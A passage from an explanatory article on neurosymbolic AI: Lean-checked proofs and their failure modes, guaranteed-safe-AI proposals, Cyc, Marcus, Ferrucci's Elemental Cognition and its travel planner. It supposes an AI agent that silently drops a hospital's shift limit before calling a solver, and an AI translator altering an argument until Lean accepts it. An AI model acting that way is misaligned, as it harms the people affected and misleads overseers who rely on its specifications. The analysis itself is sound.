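Lean is a widely used proof assistant, a program for writing mathematical proofs in a formal language, with a built-in proof checker called the kernel. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), the company's model Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof contains 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who leads a human project to formalize the theorem, reported on his blog in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that he had compiled the code and that it passed a separate checking tool.

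To trust the result, a reader needs to check the final statement, the definitions it uses and the axioms the proof assumes, and to trust the kernel, but doesn't need to read all 13 million lines. The statement is short: for n greater than 2, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, confirmed that the statement matches the version in Lean's mathematics library and that the proof uses only standard axioms.

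Some intermediate definitions differ from those in the published papers. This doesn't affect the theorem, but it matters to anyone who wants to reuse the intermediate results. It also means that a Lean proof may not show that the paper it started from is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) point out in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that an AI translating a written argument can change it until Lean accepts the result. The written argument may then still contain a mistake, even though the theorem has a valid proof.

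People still supply much of the specification. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run in which 1,000 AI agents proved Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Anthropic's researchers gave the agents 60 statements to prove, the definitions those statements used and 47 results from the first proof.

The checker can also fail. In July 2026 Lean accepted an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a claim about sequences of whole numbers. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explained in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the file exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. The file also passed an older version of an independent checker, which had a different bug. The developers produced a fix within an hour of receiving the report.

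The security researcher Marc Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, showed that another Lean bug allowed a bogus proof only a few lines long. The bug was not in the kernel, and an extra assumption appeared in Lean's list of axioms. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes four additional checkers that now come with Lean. One has its own computer-checked proof of consistency, which assumes that standard set theory is consistent.

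More checkers do not help if the statement itself is wrong. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately misstated Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The misstated version measured how far the sum of two primes was from the target number using Lean's subtraction for natural numbers, which gives 0 whenever the true result would be negative. Because 6 − 20 then equals 0, 3 and 3 appeared to add up to 20, and the same was true for any other even number from 6 upwards. All six checks accepted the proof, just as the engine in the six-city example proved that an unsellable route was the shortest.

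Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recommends testing AI-written Lean code before relying on it. The statement of a famous theorem is manageable to check because it fits on one line and mathematicians agree on what it means. Business rules are much harder to review. For example, Amazon's system turned one 274-page policy document into 1,467 rules.

### Proposals to prove whole AI systems safe

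In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed extending formal guarantees to AI systems that act in the world. Their approach needs a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification that defines which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification within the world model. The proof may be absolute, or it may put a limit on the probability of harm:

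P(unacceptable outcome, according to the world model) ≤ ε.

People would write or approve both the specification and the world model, probably with help from AI. An airline decides which tickets are valid, so its fare rules are correct by definition once someone has written them down accurately, but a world model of a disease or a power grid can be written exactly as intended and still be wrong about the world.

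Andrew Dickson made this objection in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argued that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world, and that no one has sufficiently accurate models of the biological and social systems involved in the most serious AI risks. Supporters can answer that a world model can include uncertainty, overestimate danger where knowledge is poor, and cover only a narrow task, so it need not predict everything. This is a good answer for something like an industrial controller, whose surroundings engineers already know how to model, but it is much less convincing for a general agent that writes software, persuades people and enters situations its designers did not foresee.

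### Auditable decisions and an agent's goals

Elemental Cognition's approach makes decisions auditable. If its degree planner finds that a student can't graduate next year, the student can see which requirement prevents this, and the university can check that requirement against its own regulations. If the rule is wrong, a single correction fixes it for every student. With a language model alone, the explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

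This kind of trust depends on people having agreed on the rules and on the engine making the decision. A general agent also chooses what to work on, which questions to send to a solver and what to do with the results. Suppose such an agent manages a hospital's nursing roster and removes the limit of two shifts a day before calling the engine. The engine will return a provably optimal roster that exhausts the nurses. An auditor can discover the missing limit by comparing the specification with the hospital's rules, but the proof doesn't show why the agent removed it or whether it would do something similar elsewhere.

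## How does it compare with Gary Marcus and other advocates, and what influence has it had?

Elemental Cognition could get its rules from its customers, since an airline knows its fares and a university knows its degree requirements. Gary Marcus has argued for decades that AI should combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning. He wants this combination to produce machines that people could trust with almost any question, and nobody has a complete list of rules for that.

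### What Marcus thinks trustworthy AI needs

Marcus bases his case partly on 1998 experiments with small neural networks. He described one in World Science Festival's *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI “Reasoning”*, a recent interview with the physicist Brian Greene. The network had to learn the rule f(x) = x by copying binary numbers, and every number in its training examples ended in the same digit. It then copied most new numbers with that ending correctly, but failed when the last digit changed, because it had not learned the general rule from those examples.

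He thinks today's models still break down outside their training data. This is hard to test because outsiders rarely know what the training data contained. But the planning results of Corrêa and colleagues are some evidence against his view, because Gemini 3.1 Pro solved most of their newly written tasks even when random strings replaced the familiar names.

In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) proposed an alternative to using language models alone. Douglas Lenat had led Cyc, a four-decade project to write down common sense in a form that a computer can reason with. They argued that language models produce plausible text but handle knowledge, reasoning and world models badly. In one of their examples, ChatGPT said that Romeo kills himself at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*. When they asked whether he dies during the play, it replied that there was no way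 to know.

They listed 16 capabilities that a general AI should have before people trust it where mistakes have serious consequences. For instance, it should be able to explain any answer, including the source of each fact, and withdraw a conclusion when new information contradicts it. It should also recognise that a statement can be true in one context and false in another, and let everyone affected by its ethical principles inspect them.

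### How Cyc reasons

Cyc's staff wrote its knowledge by hand. They might start with a sentence such as "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet". Readers know that the wet head belongs to the horse because horses have heads and barns do not, so the staff would record that fact. They would then look for the most general version that still usually holds, such as "animals have heads", and write it in logic. This work took about 2,000 person-years and produced tens of millions of assertions.

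General rules save a lot of writing. Cyc would need about 10,000² = 100 million separate statements like "a moose is not a mouse" to cover the 10,000 most common types of living thing. Its staff instead connected Cyc to the standard biological classification and added one rule: assume that two groups have no members in common unless one is part of the other.

Most of these rules have exceptions. Lenat and Marcus give the example of a parent who sees their daughter take her first step. Cyc can infer that the parent is smiling, because people love their children, are happy when someone they love achieves something, and smile when they are happy. Each deduction is valid, but the conclusion is only very likely, because some parents don't smile. Cyc therefore collects arguments for and against an answer and gives more weight to the more specific ones. If Fred is a Spaniard from Vitoria, a rule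 about what people in Vitoria speak at home outweighs a rule about Spaniards in general.

Lenat and Marcus write that Cyc often produces arguments of a hundred steps. If each step held 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). The real figure could be much higher, because Cyc can compare several arguments for the same answer, but errors still compound when a reasoning engine's premises are rules of thumb. Elemental Cognition avoided this problem by choosing domains such as airline fares, where a rule either applies or doesn't.

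Another difference is that Elemental Cognition's engine, given enough time, can prove that no valid itinerary exists. Cyc gave up that kind of guarantee, so if it finds no argument for a conclusion, one may still exist. Its language, a higher-order logic, can express statements about beliefs, hopes and other statements, but general reasoning in such a language is extremely slow. Cyc therefore relies on more than 1,100 specialised reasoners, including one that follows chains of locations and another that balances chemical equations. It once had a general theorem prover as a last resort, but the team switched it off after it timed out on more than a million queries in a row.

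### Marcus and Ferrucci compared

| | Marcus | Ferrucci |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main fault in language models | They generalise poorly beyond their training data and lack stable knowledge of the world | They mix language, logic and data, and do not give the reasons behind an answer |
| Remedy | Neural networks joined to explicit knowledge, reasoning and world models | Language models as the interface to a reasoning engine |
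| Scope | General intelligence | By 2024, business problems with strict rules |
| Source of knowledge | In Cyc, specialists who write down common sense | The customer's experts, databases and documents |
| Public role | Mainly a critic | Mainly a builder |

Marcus objects to how neural networks learn, so his argument would apply equally to a network trained on images or numbers. Ferrucci objected mainly to using natural language for exact reasoning. A model that translated every problem into precise code and ran it would answer much of Ferrucci's objection, but Marcus could still ask whether it would translate an unfamiliar problem correctly.

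They would also need different logics. Lenat and Marcus warned that restricting an AI to a simpler, faster logic leaves it with a "baby-talk" language, which they thought would stop it from becoming a trustworthy general AI. For example, "Every Swede has a king" and "Every Swede has a mother" have the same grammar, but all Swedes share one king and do not all share one mother. Kalyanpur and colleagues found with LLM-ARC that answer set programming, the method behind Elemental Cognition's engine, is weak in roughly this area. The weakness matters little for a fare rule about known cities and flights, but it would matter a great deal for a system meant to understand ordinary conversation.

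The difference in scope came about gradually. Ferrucci told the writer Martin Ford, in an interview published by Packt, that he did not think artificial general intelligence required an enormous breakthrough. He thought researchers already knew how to build it and only had to demonstrate this. By 2024 he was talking to Life Stories about "tough enterprise problems". He may still have hoped to achieve general intelligence, but the company's evidence concerns enterprise problems.

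Both approaches take a lot of work to encode knowledge. Barua, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning in Large Language Models*, call the difficulty of encoding human knowledge in logic the "knowledge engineering bottleneck", and ask how hybrid systems can avoid bringing it back. Elemental Cognition made the task smaller by covering one business at a time, and easier by having a language model draft the rules in Cogent. Lenat and Marcus proposed something similar for Cyc. They had asked GPT-3 to translate a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date. The translation looked impressive at first, but it had the date touching the object. They still thought it might be easier for Cyc to repair a garbled translation than to start from English alone.

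The two camps were most alike in how they wanted to use causal reasoning. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, Cyc took statistical links between patients' mutations and their diseases and looked for a chain of biological steps that could explain each link. A chain might also predict something else, such as slightly raised vitamin D, which researchers could check in the patient records. In December 2022, Ferrucci described a similar division of labour in which language models would generate hypotheses and "causal models" would reason about them, according to a ZDNET report quoted in New Savanna's *ZDNET's report on AI Debate 3* (2022). The LLM Sandwich uses language models differently, since its engine finds the answer itself.

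### What they have said about each other

Ferrucci made those remarks at a debate that Marcus co-organised. He compared exploring GPT-3 to exploring a new planet, but called it "ultimately unsatisfying" because it gave outputs without the reasons for them. Marcus wrote afterwards, in *An epic AI Debate*, that Ferrucci "like me called for hybrid approaches".

Marcus later interviewed him about Watson for a podcast, Aventine's *And the winner is…Watson!*, and called him "probably one of the greatest technical managers in the history of AI". Marcus had expected Watson to lose. In the conversation with Greene, he called it "a fantastic piece of engineering" but said it succeeded because 99% of Jeopardy! answers are titles of Wikipedia pages, so it could look for the nearest page without really understanding the question.

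This praise is for Watson and hybrid AI in general, not for the performance of Elemental Cognition's products. Ferrucci does not seem to have commented publicly on Marcus's views.

The contrast between critic and builder is also slightly overstated, since Marcus founded a machine learning company, Geometric Intelligence, and sold it to Uber. But his influence comes mostly from argument, and he now argues that the industry is coming round to his position. Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* (2026) summarises him as saying at the Bug Bash conference that large AI companies had quietly adopted symbolic methods while still claiming in public that scaling would be enough. He told Greene that most recent progress had come from the "harness", the conventional software around a language model, but his claim leaves out the gains from training models to reason.

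### Learning the rules from a network

The computer scientist Artur d'Avila Garcez, who also spoke at the 2022 debate, wants symbolic knowledge to come largely from neural networks. *Neurosymbolic AI: towards sound reasoning and causal learning and the road to AGI* (d'Avila Garcez, 2025) describes a cycle that he summarizes as "learn a little, reason a little, repeat". Developers train a network, extract a symbolic description of what it has learned, reason about that description, and build the corrected knowledge back into the network before training it further.

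In one example, a network learns from pictures of block towers which tower is taller. An extraction method then recovers the general rule that if tower A is taller than B, and B is taller than C, then A is taller than C. The values of handwritten digits follow the same pattern, although nothing in a picture of a 7 shows that it is greater than a 3. Developers could therefore reuse the rule to train a network on digits with less data. Once the rule is in logical form, it also applies to towers far taller than any in the training pictures.

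D'Avila Garcez would classify the LLM Sandwich as a hybrid system, with a neural part and a symbolic part that communicate. His main interest is integration, in which logic shapes the network through its architecture or through training penalties for breaking rules. If this worked at scale, it would reduce the need for experts to write everything down. It would also lose a strength of the company's approach, because an airline can declare its fare rules correct, but a rule extracted from a network only approximates what the network does.

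D'Avila Garcez measures that approximation by its "fidelity", how closely the rule matches the network's behaviour. He also argues that reasoning with the extracted rules eliminates the build-up of errors seen in networks. This is true of the reasoning steps, but if a rule is wrong about some cases, exact logic will carry the mistake through to the conclusion. He says that extraction is the main bottleneck, and that for networks as large as language models it is "a daunting task, if not impossible". His examples are small, so for now this is more a research programme than an alternative that a business could buy.

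### A commercial relative

Augmented Intelligence (AUI) sells a product much closer to Elemental Cognition's. Its system, Apollo-1, uses language models for dialogue and symbolic computation for decisions, according to a press release carried in TechIntelPro's *AUI Acquires Quack AI to Boost Customer Service Agents* (2026). AUI aims it at conversations in which a company's agent must complete a task, such as opening an account or processing a purchase. Getting each step of a procedure right is a different problem from finding the best of a vast number of valid itineraries, though both require following rules exactly.

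AUI says in the release that it has raised $60 million, employs about 60 people and works in partnership with Google. It also calls Apollo-1 the world's first neurosymbolic AI model. That is hard to accept, because oneworld had finished its first trials of a neurosymbolic travel planner by May 2023. The release includes no test results. AUI was founded in 2017, only two years after Elemental Cognition, and nothing in its account suggests that it took the design from Elemental Cognition. Its funding shows that investors still see a market for this kind of product.

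### How well did the travel planner do?

The oneworld planner is the best evidence that Elemental Cognition's approach worked outside a research paper. In May 2023, oneworld reported that customers who used it were four times more likely to create bookable itineraries that met their requirements than customers who used the standard interface. The alliance did not publish the underlying rates or explain how it assigned customers to each version. If the keenest travellers chose the new tool, that would explain part of the difference. The comparison was also with a web form, not with the human agents through whom most people still booked these trips.

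Users can create an itinerary without buying the trip, and the trade publication PhocusWire reported that oneworld's chief executive, Rob Gurney, would not say how many of those users had booked. Later, Google Cloud's *oneworld*, a customer story, quoted an alliance vice-president, Roger Blackburn, as saying that conversions had risen fivefold since the planner's introduction. Conversions are closer to what a business cares about, but this figure also lacks a baseline, a period and a number of sales. It could mean a rise from 0.1% of visitors to 0.5%, or from 10% to 50%. Google also had a reason to publish good news, because Elemental Cognition was its partner and used its Gemini models.

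The Google story gives more detail on how the planner was built. Elemental Cognition loaded a year of global airline schedules and the fare rules, produced a prototype within weeks and deployed the finished application in six months. A database supplied current flight data and recorded customer sessions so that developers could study errors. Six months is fairly short for such a complicated product, though an airline alliance with settled fare rules was probably an unusually well-prepared customer.

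Greg Burnham, a product manager at the company, told PhocusWire how the team had tested the planner. Friends and family tried it first, then paid crowd workers attempted to book their dream trips while the team tracked where they ran into trouble. Developers could test each rule separately and trust the engine to combine them. Testing rules one at a time would not reveal a missing rule, but Burnham said the team also validated itineraries against the airline booking system, which gave them an independent check on the specification. If the planner had allowed a trip that entered Asia too many times, the booking system could have rejected it. Many businesses that might want a reasoning engine have no second system to check against.

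Independent accounts from travellers are much harder to find. Burnham mentioned one person who had called the planner "better than a human", but that anecdote comes from the company. On the frequent-flyer forum FlyerTalk, Mwenenzi (2023) reposted oneworld's announcement in *Oneworld booking and pricing experiences* and added, "Lets see if it works. IT projects never seem to go to plan." The doubt is reasonable, but the post doesn't describe any experience of using the planner. It is unclear whether oneworld still runs the planner in late 2026.

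### Press and expert opinion

The company attracted attention before ChatGPT made language models famous. In August 2022 the New York Times published Steve Lohr's profile "One Man's Dream of Fusing A.I. With Common Sense", which is excerpted in New Savanna's *Elemental Cognition is ready to deploy hybrid AI technology in practical systems* (2022). The profile described the round-the-world planner as recently developed, which helps date the company's work. It is a sign of interest in Ferrucci and his idea, but weak evidence that the technology was reliable.

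The most favourable outside assessment came from Wladawsky-Berger, who discloses that Ferrucci is a former IBM colleague. His 2024 essay mostly relays Ferrucci's explanations and the company's scores against GPT-4, so it does not provide a second test. He also adds an argument from neuroscience. Brain scans suggest that the regions people use for language are not active when they do arithmetic or solve problems, and he sees the company as separating language from reasoning in the same way.

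The comparison gives some support to separating the two jobs, but less to using a logic engine, because the brain regions that solve problems are neural networks too. A developer could accept the brain research and still build a second neural network for reasoning, or train one network that develops specialised parts.

### Influence on research, and parallel designs

Several research groups now build systems that resemble LLM-ARC, in which a language model writes a logic program and a solver's feedback helps it fix mistakes. In *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026), models write programs for the solver Clingo and revise them after seeing its output. The researchers allowed up to ten revisions, but the models needed only 2.18 on average. *A Solver-in-the-Loop Framework for Improving LLMs on Answer Set Programming* (2025) uses the solver earlier, generating training examples automatically and, while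 a model is writing, filtering out faulty pieces of a program and ranking the rest. This training improved several models on puzzles about assigning things to one another, which are similar to the company's staffing problem but simpler.

These similarities are weak evidence of influence. A solver returns an error or an unexpected answer when a program is wrong, so anyone who connects one to a language model will soon think of sending that result back to the model. Other researchers had published the basic design before Elemental Cognition described its own in 2024. *Modeling Next-Token Prediction as Left-Nested Intuitionistic Implication* (2026) reviews work that uses language models to translate English into logic, including a 2023 system by Yang and colleagues with reusable ASP modules. *Can LLMs Solve ASP Problems?* (2025) mentions NL2ASP, a 2024 system by Borroto, Kareem and Ricca that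 turns specifications in ordinary language into ASP programs. Elemental Cognition had a working planner by August 2022, so it probably did not get the idea from these systems either.

Marcus's paper with Lenat clearly influenced at least one later paper. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) extends their list of 16 capabilities but looks for an alternative to Cyc, which it describes as proprietary and complex. It says Cyc had a lukewarm reception outside Lenat's company, Cycorp, possibly because the system was closed.

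Elemental Cognition may have limited its influence in the same way. Cogent was proprietary, so outside researchers could read about the language but could not freely build on it, whereas Clingo is available to anyone. The most direct continuation of the company's work is at the Institute for Advanced Enterprise AI, where Ferrucci and Özcan later developed a very similar design.
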